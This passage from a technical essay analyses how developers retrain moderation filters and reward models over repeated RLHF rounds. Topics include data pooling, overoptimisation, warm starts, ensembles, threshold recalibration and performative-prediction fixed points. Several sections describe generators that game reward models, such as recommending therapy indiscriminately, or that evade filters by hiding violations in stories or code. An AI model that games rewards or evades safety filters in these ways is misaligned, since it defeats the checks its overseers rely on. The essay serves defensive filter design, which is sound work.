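To check that this did more than enlarge the dataset, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the first model's answers, while the other used an even split between the first model, an intermediate system and the newer tuned generators. Workers clearly preferred the generator trained against the mixed-data reward model, so newer comparisons were more useful than an equal number of old ones.

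However, this evidence concerns helpfulness, since the weekly refreshes added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none about harm. In the earlier harm data, workers had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so it rarely showed what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Some early generators learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar schedule on a larger scale, with weekly batches totaling over 1.4 million comparisons. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected preferences on answers from the latest model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text from a generator whose outputs weren't in its training data.

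Accuracy also depended heavily on how similar the two answers were. Meta's safety reward model picked the better answer 94.3% of the time when annotators had rated it "significantly better". This fell to 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for pairs that were nearly equal, where guessing would get 50%. As a generator improves, its answers to a prompt may become harder to tell apart, which lowers measured accuracy even if the reward model is as good as before. Bai and colleagues' final reward model scored 74% on comparisons from their first model but 67% on comparisons from the tuned generators. A developer therefore has to run the old and new filters on the same texts to find out whether the new one is better.

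More recent production data suggest that refreshes remain necessary. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on repeatedly improving a chat model in production, reports that reward models were right on only 50% to 60% of comparisons from batches collected after their training. Accuracy on a batch rose once the developers added it to the training data, but adding newer batches barely improved accuracy on older ones, so even a lot of new data does not replace the old data.

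### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared most of the options systematically. Their experiments concern reward models for general preferences, not moderation filters. The generator had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. Each round went as follows:

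1. The current generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trained on the comparisons, starting from the same weights in every round.
4. A generator trained against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds per method and repeated most settings with eight random seeds (one setting had only four).

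In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once tuning passed a KL divergence of about 200 nats. With the generator reset each round, fourth-round gold scores stayed positive at that distance whether the reward model trained on only the newest data, a fixed-size sample or all the data pooled. Pooling gave the highest scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, and the sample did slightly better than the newest data alone. The ranking was the same in the second round.

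The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth with every method. Average scores understated it, because the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence.

Most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the extra data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. With equal amounts of data, including older rounds helped only a little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also link overoptimisation to the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

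Wolf and colleagues' experiments don't show severe forgetting either. A reward model trained on only the newest data still produced a better generator than the first round did. But in moderation, one kind of violation may supply 80 examples in one round and five in the next, and general preferences have no obvious counterpart to this. I therefore expect discarding old data to damage a moderation filter more than it did the reward model here. The simulated labels were also consistent from round to round, whereas real moderation policies change. Pooling labels from an outdated policy with new ones teaches the filter the wrong rules.

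### When new data lack contrast

Pooling also helps when tuning has made the generator's outputs more alike. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers trained a generator using preference data that favoured an unwanted trait. They then sampled answers to 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, pooled the rankings with the earlier data and tuned the original model again. By then nearly all the generator's answers had the trait, so in most new pairs both answers had it, and those pairs did not train the reward model to favour it. Over repeated rounds the trait spread less, but answer quality also improved less.

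The contrast can also disappear from a filter's data. If almost every new output opens with a disclaimer, whether or not a violation follows, the filter can't learn from the newest round how to score text without disclaimers, but it can learn this from older rounds.

Some ways of weighting the data would throw this advantage away. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) mentions importance weighting as one approach to repeated retraining. In its standard form, importance weighting multiplies an old text's influence by how much more or less likely the current generator is to write it:

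$$w(y)=\frac{G_{\text{now}}(y)}{G_{\text{then}}(y)}$$

This makes the pooled data representative of current traffic. But a violation that has become 20 times rarer then gets a twentieth of the weight in training, so the filter can stop detecting it almost as easily as one trained on only the newest data.

### Fresh weights or continued training

Continuing to train the old filter takes less compute than starting over, but it is another way the old filter's mistakes can persist, because they are stored in the weights even if every new label is correct.

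Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a separate problem with continuing to train an existing network. Networks trained on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on unseen examples than networks trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both halves came from the same distribution, so a change in the data can't explain the gap. The same procedure did not significantly harm logistic regression, a much simpler classifier. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests, plausibly, that the network has to overwrite features it has already learned, which can be harder than learning from random weights.

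It's unclear how much of this applies to moderation filters, because a "fresh" filter normally starts from a pretrained language model and so also has features to overwrite. Developers have mostly restarted. Bai and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model each round, and Deng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues trained their adversarial filters from scratch. None of these projects compared restarting with continuing to train the existing model, so restarting is cautious but unproven.

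### Combining several filters

Keeping old filters in service is another way to preserve what they learned. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores of several reward models:

- Take the average. If one model greatly overrates an answer, the average still rewards it.
- Take the lowest score. The generator then gains only if it fools every model.
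- Take the average and subtract a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance of the scores times a constant.

One study trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some experiments made 25% of the labels wrong. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest of the five scores and penalising disagreement between the models both prevented overoptimisation when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

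Wolf and colleagues instead combined reward models from different rounds. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights was not clearly better than using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, using the average or the lowest score worked much better and nearly matched pooling the data.

For moderation, using the lowest reward means blocking a text if any filter flags it. This protects against forgetting, since the old filter still catches what it used to. But its false alarms become permanent, because a text it flags is blocked even if the new filter passes it. Adding filters can also increase the total number of false alarms. Three filters that each flag 2% of harmless texts will together flag between 2% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. An old filter may be more useful for choosing texts for people to review than for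 blocking them automatically.

### Resetting or continuing the generator

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by returning the generator to its starting point each round. When they kept training the previous round's generator, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. They also tried starting from weights partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. Results then improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but this method couldn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

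The formula for ideal tuning suggests why errors persist. If each round starts from the previous generator and penalises distance from it, the rewards accumulate:

$$G_k(y)\;\propto\;G_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(y)+r_2(y)+\dots+r_k(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With a reset, only $r_k$ appears. Suppose the first filter wrongly flagged a harmless kind of answer and every later filter passes it. With a 0/1 reward and $\beta=1/3$, a continued generator still writes that answer at about 5% of its original rate relative to answers that have always passed. A reset generator returns to the original relative rate. In real training, a continued generator has even more trouble recovering, because long tuning makes outputs less varied and a model can't learn to prefer answers it never tries.

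Resetting also has drawbacks. The generator loses anything it had correctly learned, and each round can move it only a limited distance from the same starting point. *Llama 2* describes a compromise in which Meta started each version from the base model but trained it on the best-scoring answers sampled from recent versions. At first Meta used only answers from the previous version. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta began including top answers from all earlier versions. It reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures. Pooling answers across versions seems to help the generator for much the same reason that pooling helps the filter.

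### Why the threshold needs resetting

A retrained filter's scores depend on the share of violations in its training data, which is usually far higher than in real traffic. If the filter is calibrated on a training set with a share $\pi_{\text{train}}$ of violations, and the share in traffic is $\pi_{\text{now}}$, the odds that a text with score $f$ is a violation are

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}/(1-\pi_{\text{now}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

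When violations make up 30% of the training data and 0.5% of traffic, a text scored 0.5 has a 1.2% chance of being a violation. To block only texts that are more likely than not to be violations, the developer would need a threshold of about 0.988. This threshold shifts whenever the developer changes which old examples to keep. It is only a first guess, because tuning also changes the mix of violations.

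The rescoring of a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, mentioned earlier, shows how this can affect a threshold. Originally, about 25,000 texts, each a prompt with its continuation, fell in each quarter of the score range. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored them in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, only 5,228 were left in the top quarter. A website that blocked texts above 0.75 would have blocked about four-fifths fewer of these texts without changing anything. With the later version, 24,947 texts scored at least 0.5, so lowering the threshold to 0.5 would have restored the number of blocks, though not necessarily the same ones.

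No single conversion between old and new scores will work for every generator. In Pozzobon and colleagues' tests, the update made one detoxification method look worse relative to its competitors and another look better. Developers also sometimes change what a score means on purpose. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that the new model's scores are calibrated to reflect the likelihood of a violation, so a threshold chosen for the old scores may not mean the same thing on the new ones.

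The safest method is to choose the threshold using a fresh, independently labeled random sample of current outputs. False alarms are easy to control this way because harmless texts are plentiful. If 20 of 2,000 harmless texts score above a proposed threshold, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. Measuring recall at that threshold requires a larger audit of passed texts, as described in the previous section.

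### A frozen test set of old violations

To detect forgetting, the developer needs a test set of violations from earlier rounds that never enters the training data. A sample of current traffic can't reveal forgetting because it contains few of the violations that tuning has suppressed. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that public benchmarks use a fixed control set and rescore it whenever someone adds a model, to reveal unannounced changes in the filter.

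The test should use the threshold at which the new filter will run. At a threshold of 0.5, a filter can miss old violations just because its scores are lower overall, or have high recall because it flags everything. Including harmless texts on the same subjects helps to distinguish these cases. If recall on old violations falls while the false-alarm rate on the harmless texts stays the same, the filter has probably lost some of what it had learned.

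The test needs enough examples of each kind of violation to reveal a drop in recall. With 50 examples, a fall from 90% to 80% means the filter missed only five more texts, which could easily be chance. Even a perfect result shows only that the new filter still recognises old violations, so the developer has to add violations from each new round to keep the test useful.

### Why a new filter can undo the generator's tuning

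A generator tuned against $f_t$ has learned which texts $f_t$ passes. When $f_{t+1}$ replaces $f_t$, some of what the generator learned no longer applies. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains what this means for a related system at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire. When the filter in that system flags an answer, a language model rewrites the answer and the same filter checks it again. If the rewrite fails, the system blocks it.

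An automated optimiser wrote the instructions for the rewriting model, whose weights stayed fixed. In the public version, the reward weighted passing the filter at 0.6, relevance at 0.3 and separately judged harmlessness at 0.1, with extra penalties for the worst failures. On 1,250 test conversations, the internal version reduced blocked answers from 9.6% to 0.24% and raised useful answers from 86% to 95%. The number of harmful answers that users saw stayed at 30, because the filter had never flagged those answers.

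Hu and colleagues say that developers who adopt a new filter must collect the answers it flags, label them independently, optimise the instructions again, recheck the safety rules and repeat the evaluation of the whole system. They can keep the parts that classify a user's topic and intent, because those weren't trained using the filter. Hu and colleagues optimised separate instructions for two filters but didn't test either set with the other filter, so it is unknown how much worse instructions work with a filter they weren't optimised for.

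The dependence should be harder to remove when it is in the generator's weights. Some rewrites in Hu and colleagues' review omitted crisis hotlines that the original answers had included. If a later filter correctly passes the original answers, the rewriting model no longer changes them and the hotlines return. But a generator that had learned to leave hotlines out would keep omitting them until someone retrained it. A new filter that recognises previously missed violations will also start blocking answers that the generator has learned to give, so users will see more refusals until the next round of tuning.

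## When repeated retraining settles at a fixed point

A developer who keeps retraining a filter wants each version to differ less from the last. If it does, the filter is approaching a *fixed point*, a filter that stays the same when retrained on the data it induces. The theory of such loops comes from research on *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the data it is supposed to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework with the example of a bank. If the bank predicts that a customer will probably default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

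### Stable filters and best filters

Let $\theta$ stand for the filter's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of labelled texts that the developer would collect after deploying it. In the moderation loop, the map from $\theta$ to $D(\theta)$ covers tuning the generator, sampling its outputs and labelling them. Retraining then chooses

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

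where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the filter's loss on a labelled text $z$. Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimisation*. They assume that deploying the same filter twice produces the same data, which suits a developer who resets the generator every round better than one who keeps tuning the previous version.

A filter is *stable* if no other filter has a lower loss on the data that the stable filter induces. The *best* filter is the one with the lowest loss on its own induced data, $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can be different filters. Each coin has a feature $X$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\frac12+\theta X$, and the true probability is $\frac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, retraining settles at $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$. When $X=1$, the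 model then predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches the true probability. But the best value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.33, where the model predicts 83% and the true probability is 77%. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the more extreme prediction makes the outcome easier to predict.

A moderation filter can be both stable and optimal and still be useless. Suppose it flags everything except refusals, and the generator learns to refuse every request. The filter now makes no mistakes on the generator's output, so retraining gives no reason to change it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a related problem with models that predict how people or systems will respond to them. Such models usually have fixed points where their predictions are perfectly calibrated but can score arbitrarily badly.

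### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$. If two filters differ by $\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, the data they induce differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. The distance between datasets here is the least average distance one would have to move the examples to turn one dataset into the other.
- Curvature, $\gamma$. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises around its minimum.
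- Smoothness, $M$. This limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/M$, retraining converges to a single stable filter from any starting point.

To see why, write $G(\theta)$ for the filter that results from retraining on $D(\theta)$, and compare two starting filters, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $M\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$ at any point. At $G(\theta')$, the slope of the second loss is zero, so the slope of the first is no larger than this. But the slope of the first loss at distance $d$ from its minimum, $G(\theta)$, must be at least $\gamma d$. Therefore

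$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon M}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

If the fraction is below 1, retraining brings any two filters closer together. Retraining doesn't move the stable filter, so every other filter gets closer to it each round. With a fraction of 0.5, about 3% of the original distance remains after five rounds.

If the data react too abruptly to the model's predictions, there may be no stable point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1.

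A filter's threshold can cause a similar jump. Under ideal tuning with a 0/1 reward and a KL weight of 1/3, lowering a text's score from 0.51 to 0.49 can make it about 20 times as common relative to other texts. With the graded reward $1-f(y)$, the same change makes it only 6% more common, so a graded reward should make the loop easier to stabilise.

Neural networks don't meet the curvature condition, because their loss can have many minima. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) replaced it with conditions on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The data must change gradually as the predictions change, and there must be a limit on how much rarer any example can become. One case they consider is people who rework a rejected social media post and resubmit it.

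Most tuning still violates these conditions. For a filter trained with squared error, ideal tuning on a graded reward violates them once it can halve one text's likelihood relative to another. With a KL weight of 1/3, it can reduce that relative likelihood by a factor of 20. The loop may still converge, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### Hardt's stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gets a more useful result by assuming more about the labels and very little about which texts appear. Suppose the model can give any text any score, and that the average label on text $x$ after deploying $f_t$ is

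$$\alpha f^*(x)+\beta f_t(x)$$

Here $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, and $\alpha$ is its strength. The number $\beta$ is now the strength of the feedback, not the KL weight. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The true watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform promotes videos with high predicted watch times.

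Squared error on any one text is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, so retraining gives

$$f_{t+1}=\alpha f^*+\beta f_t$$

How often a text appears doesn't change the best score for it, as long as its frequency isn't zero. A rarer text only contributes less to the total loss.

At a fixed point $f_{t+1}=f_t=f$, and solving for $f$ gives

$$f=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\,f^*,\qquad f_{t+1}-f=\beta\,(f_t-f)$$

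The distance to the fixed point shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ each round, so retraining converges if $\beta$ is between -1 and 1. (Perdomo and colleagues' coin is a special case, with $\beta=\varepsilon$.)

Hardt also considers adding a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ to the loss, a standard form of regularisation. The right-hand side of the retraining formula is then divided by $1+\delta$, and the fixed point becomes

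$$f_\delta=\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*$$

Retraining now converges whenever $|\beta|<1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty can stabilise feedback of any strength. The fixed point still ranks texts in the same order as $f^*$, but its scores are on a different scale.

### How long inherited mistakes last

Hardt doesn't discuss moderation filters, so applying the formula to them extends the paper. Let $f^*(x)$ be the probability that an independent label marks text $x$ as a violation. If all labels are independent, $\beta$ is 0 and $f_1=f^*$. An unrestricted filter with unlimited data would then learn the correct scores in one round, no matter how much tuning had changed the mix of texts, as long as the generator still occasionally wrote every kind of text.

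Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of the labels is inherited and the rest are independent. Each inherited label is drawn at random, with the old filter's score as the probability of "violation". The average label is then $(1-\beta)f^*+\beta f_t$, which gives

$$f_{t+1}-f^*=\beta\,(f_t-f^*)$$

This is what happens to a score that starts out wrong by 0.5:

| Share of labels inherited | Error after 1 round | Error after 5 rounds | Error after 10 rounds | Rounds until error is below 0.05 |
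|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.02 | <0.01 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 11 |
| 95% | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 45 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |

Even a modest share of independent labels eventually corrects the filter, but only if they cover the texts it gets wrong. Hardt shows that when the feedback differs between texts, the error on each text shrinks at a rate set by its own $\beta(x)$. Suppose a developer accepts the old filter's label whenever its score is very high or very low, and sends everything else to human reviewers, much as TikTok does with its labelling models. If the old filter confidently misses a violation, $\beta(x)$ for that text is close to 1, even if people supply most of the labels overall. If reviewers recheck a random 2% of the accepted labels, the error on that violation takes 35 rounds to halve.

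The independent share can vary from round to round, and the initial error still disappears as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 10% of the error remains after nine rounds, and it keeps falling towards zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

Keeping old labels slows the correction if many of them are inherited. Hardt derives this for language models trained repeatedly on a growing pool of real and generated text, and the same calculation applies to labels. Suppose the first filter learned its mistake from its training set, each round adds a batch of the same size, and 80% of the new labels are inherited. After five rounds, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.37 with pooling and to 0.16 without it. This is consistent with the earlier case for pooling, which was about keeping old texts.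 A developer can keep the texts and their independent labels but replace the inherited ones.

Repeated retraining can also amplify the effect of regularisation. With a penalty of $\delta=0.1$ and only independent labels, a text with $f^*=0.7$ gets a score of 0.64. If 80% of labels are inherited, the score settles at 0.47, because each new filter shrinks scores that the previous one had already shrunk. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 then no longer blocks the text. Lowering the threshold fixes this, since the ranking of texts hasn't changed.

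A developer who doesn't know $\beta$ can estimate it by running three successive filters on the same texts. If the scores for one text are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.32, the second change is 0.8 times the first, so the score is heading for 0 and, if there is no penalty, $\beta$ is 0.8. Hardt proves that one can calculate the fixed point this way without waiting for convergence. The developer would need to average over many texts to reduce noise, and a policy change between rounds would make the estimate wrong.

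### Copying scores and copying verdicts

Most developers would probably copy the old filter's verdict instead of drawing a random label from its score, which makes mistakes much harder to correct. Suppose the old filter scores a clear violation ($f^*=1$) at 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and 80% of the labels are inherited. If the inherited labels are drawn from the score, the next three filters score the text at 0.28, 0.42 and 0.54, and the third one catches it. If they are copied verdicts, every inherited label is "harmless", so the next filter and all later ones score the text at 0.2, below the threshold. With copied verdicts, the mistake in this example is corrected only if at least half of the labels are independent.

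Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied the same difference in models that learn from a mixture of human labels and their own. They imagine a set of photographs of health workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always chooses the likelier label calls everyone a nurse, while one that samples its labels keeps the ratio at two to one. Suppose a single training run shifts the rate of some label by at most $\delta$ from its rate in the training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total shift never exceeds

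$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

where $m$ is the number of new human labels per round and $k$ the number of new model labels. With 80% model labels, the limit is $5\delta$.

The experiments suggest that always choosing the likeliest label isn't necessarily harmful. One experiment trained an image classifier on data in which half of the images were dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. The other image experiment looked at activities where about 70% of the people in the data were women. The first model already predicted women 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds this rose to 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%. The bias of a single training run therefore mattered more than the share of model labels. But unlike a tuned generator's text, the images never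 changed in response to the model.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies admissions and lending when applicants change their features to suit the latest classifier. The classifier labels everyone it accepts as qualified, including some who aren't. The next classifier learns from those labels and accepts more people. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every round and that, with too few human labels, the classifier eventually accepts everyone. In simulations with 100 human labels and 2,000 labels copied from the classifier's decisions per round, it moved towards accepting everyone. Sampling labels according to the classifier's score, instead of copying its decisions, stabilised the process.

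In moderation, the equivalent would be a filter that passes everything. But Xie and Zhang's human labels came from applicants who hadn't yet adapted to the classifier, while independent labels on a tuned generator's current output would also cover the texts that now get past the filter.

### Texts that the generator stops writing

Hardt's result depends on *shared support*, which means that deploying a model never changes which texts are possible. A text that never appears in the training data adds nothing to the loss, so the filter can give it any score.

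Under the ideal-tuning formula, a KL penalty keeps every text possible, but some texts can become too rare to appear in any realistic sample. Suppose the filter catches 80 violations in every 10,000 outputs from the reference model. With a 0/1 reward, ideal tuning at a KL weight of 1/3 reduces these to about 4 per 10,000. At a weight of 0.1, it reduces them to roughly one in 2.8 million. The next filter may then stop catching that kind of violation, for the reasons given earlier, even if every label in its training set is correct.

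Without shared support, retraining can also have many fixed points. A generator that only refuses provides no evidence about how to score anything else, so any filter that passes refusals fits the data perfectly. Adding texts from the reference model or from earlier rounds to every training set would restore some weight to texts the generator no longer produces.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a different loop, in which a generator trains on the outputs its users choose while the users gradually come to prefer what it produces. Without outside data, the loop can settle on any single item, so that the generator produces nothing else and users prefer it. When each round also includes enough data from a fixed reference set, the system has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point.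 However, at a moderate setting for how selective users are, the paper's bound on the generator's sensitivity would require over 99% reference data. The analysis supports adding outside data but is too conservative to show how much a moderation developer needs.

### Filters that can't learn every distinction

Real filters have limited capacity, so they can't give every text its own best score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the best fit for a reward model with this limit depends on which generator wrote its training texts. Repeated retraining may therefore not arrive at the best generator, even with unlimited data and training.

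Limited capacity in a filter can prevent convergence. In an invented example, a filter can't distinguish instructions for making a weapon from instructions for safe laboratory work, so it gives both the same score. All other answers are harmless, and it scores them 0. The test set contains 120 harmful requests, which the reference model answers with weapon instructions half the time, and 50 harmless chemistry questions, which it answers with laboratory instructions 99% of the time.

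The reference model writes 60 violations and about 50 harmless sets of instructions, so the best shared score is 0.55, and the filter flags them all. Tuning with a 0/1 reward at a KL weight of 1/3 reduces the violations to 6, but the harmless instructions only to 42, because the chemistry questions have few other answers. The best shared score on this new data is 0.12, so the next filter passes everything. Tuning against that filter penalizes neither kind of instructions, so the 60 violations return and the score goes back to 0.55. If the developer resets the generator each time and trains each filter on only the newest data, the loop alternates between these two filters forever, even though all the labels are correct and both kinds of text keep appearing.

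With the graded reward, the filter's score in the same loop goes from 0.55 to 0.29, 0.42 and 0.35, and converges to 0.38. At that point the generator writes about 29 violations and 48 useful, harmless sets of instructions. The filter is calibrated, since 38% of these texts are violations, but at a threshold of 0.5 it passes all of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block all 29 violations, but also the 48 harmless texts.

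### Sampling noise and misleading tests

With limited labels, each round also adds random error, so the filter moves around near the fixed point instead of reaching it. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, show that with large samples these errors are approximately normal, with a spread that depends on noise from earlier rounds as well as the current one. This allows confidence intervals around each round's result.

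Under the inherited-label formula with 80% inherited labels, independent random errors settle at about 1.7 times the size of one round's error. A mistake that every training run repeats in the same direction grows to five times its original size, the same factor as in Taori and Hashimoto's bound. For example, if each retraining pushes scores for some kind of violation down by 0.02, they end up 0.10 too low.

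Inherited labels can also hide such mistakes from the developer. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model influences the sample used to train it, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the model's predictions fit the sample but are wrong for the population. A test set with inherited labels could have this effect. If 80% of its labels are copied from a filter that misses every violation of one kind, that filter will appear to be wrong about only 20% of the texts with that violation.

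### Choosing a threshold that changes the data

The threshold is part of the feedback too, because a generator tuned against a looser threshold may begin to write texts that it used to avoid. A threshold that looks safe on current outputs may therefore be unsafe once the developer adopts it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose a way to deal with this. They start from a threshold so strict that it rules out the error in question, which for a moderation filter would mean blocking everything, and loosen it in steps:

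1. Collect and label a sample under the current threshold.
2. For each looser threshold, calculate the error rate it would have had on that sample. Add a margin for sampling error and a second margin, proportional to the size of the step, for how much the data might change in response.
3. Move to the loosest threshold for which the total stays within the chosen limit.
4. Repeat until the steps become too small to be worthwhile.

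Suppose a developer wants missed violations to make up at most 1% of outputs, and the filter currently blocks texts that score 0.10 or more. At a threshold of 0.15, the missed-violation rate in the sample is 0.4%, the sampling margin is 0.3 points and the margin for changes in the data is 0.2 points. The total is 0.9%, so the developer can raise the threshold to 0.15. At 0.20, the sample rate rises to 0.5% and the margin for changes in the data rises to 0.4 points, while the sampling margin stays at 0.3 points. The total is then 1.2%, which exceeds the 1% limit.

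Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every threshold used along the way stays within the limit. The second margin is the weak point because it has to exceed the true sensitivity of the data, which the developer doesn't know. It would need to be larger if many outputs scored close to the threshold, as Ball and Haupt expect after tuning. Li and colleagues tested the method on credit default. It adjusts only the threshold of a fixed model, so a developer would have to repeat it after retraining the filter. The developer could take the early steps on test prompts to avoid blocking every answer to real users.

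### Error guarantees at the fixed point

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when a developer can guarantee a model's error rate at the fixed point. They use *conformal prediction*, in which a model may return more than one label, and the set of labels must contain the correct one at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. A moderation filter could return "harmless", "violation" or both, and a person could review the texts that get both.

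Whether a coverage guarantee is possible depends on a sensitivity $L$, which limits how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee 90% coverage in every environment, however much data it has, unless it sometimes returns both labels for every input. If $L$ is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, so it takes 4 times as much data at $L=0.5$ as at $L=0$, and 100 times as much at $L=0.9$.

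Mahrous and Di Pietro's proof for $L<1$ uses the same equation as the inherited-label calculation for a single text, with $L$ as the inherited share. At 80%, a developer who can't tell which labels are inherited would need 25 times as many labels. A developer who records where each label came from can discard the inherited ones, and then needs only five times as many labels in total to get the same number of independent ones.

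The model doesn't have to reach the fixed point exactly. If it is within a distance $d$, coverage at the fixed point falls short of the target by at most $L\times d$. At $L=0.6$ and a distance of 0.05, a 90% guarantee becomes 87%. The developer has to deploy the final model and calibrate it on fresh data from that deployment. In a partly simulated credit-scoring test where applicants adapted to the model, calibrating on old data left coverage well below 90%. Retraining first and then calibrating on new data kept coverage close to 90%, but predictions became much less precise when applicants adapted strongly.

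For moderation, a guarantee that averages over all texts isn't enough, because violations are so rare that a filter could label everything "harmless" and still meet a 90% target. The developer would have to calibrate separately on violations, which requires a representative sample of the violations that the generator still produces.

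## When the generator is rewarded for the filter's mistakes

In the adversarial version of the loop, a text that fools the filter earns the generator a reward and adds to the filter's loss. The contest is *zero-sum* if one side's gain exactly equals the other's loss. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Repeated retraining may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists.

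### A loop that never settles

Suppose the generator can hide a violation in a story or in computer code, and the filter has room to learn only one of these styles. It catches every violation in the style it has learned and none in the other. If the first filter has learned stories, the loop runs like this:

1. Tuning moves the generator to code, and every violation passes.
2. The developer retrains the filter on the newest texts. It learns code and forgets stories.
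3. Tuning moves the generator back to stories, and every violation passes again.
4. The next filter learns stories, and the loop is back where it started.

A developer who tests each new filter on the newest texts will measure 100% recall, but recall falls to zero as soon as the generator adapts.

This game has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, with even odds. The filter then catches half of all violations, whichever style the generator uses. To play this strategy, the developer could train two filters and pick one at random for each answer. (Running both on every answer would be better, but in this example the limit to one style stands for everything that a real filter has no room to learn.)

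If one style is harder to detect, the developer should use the filter trained on that style more often. Suppose a filter trained on stories catches 90% of violations in stories, while one trained on code catches 60% of violations in code. At equilibrium, the developer uses the code filter 60% of the time and catches 36% of violations in either style.

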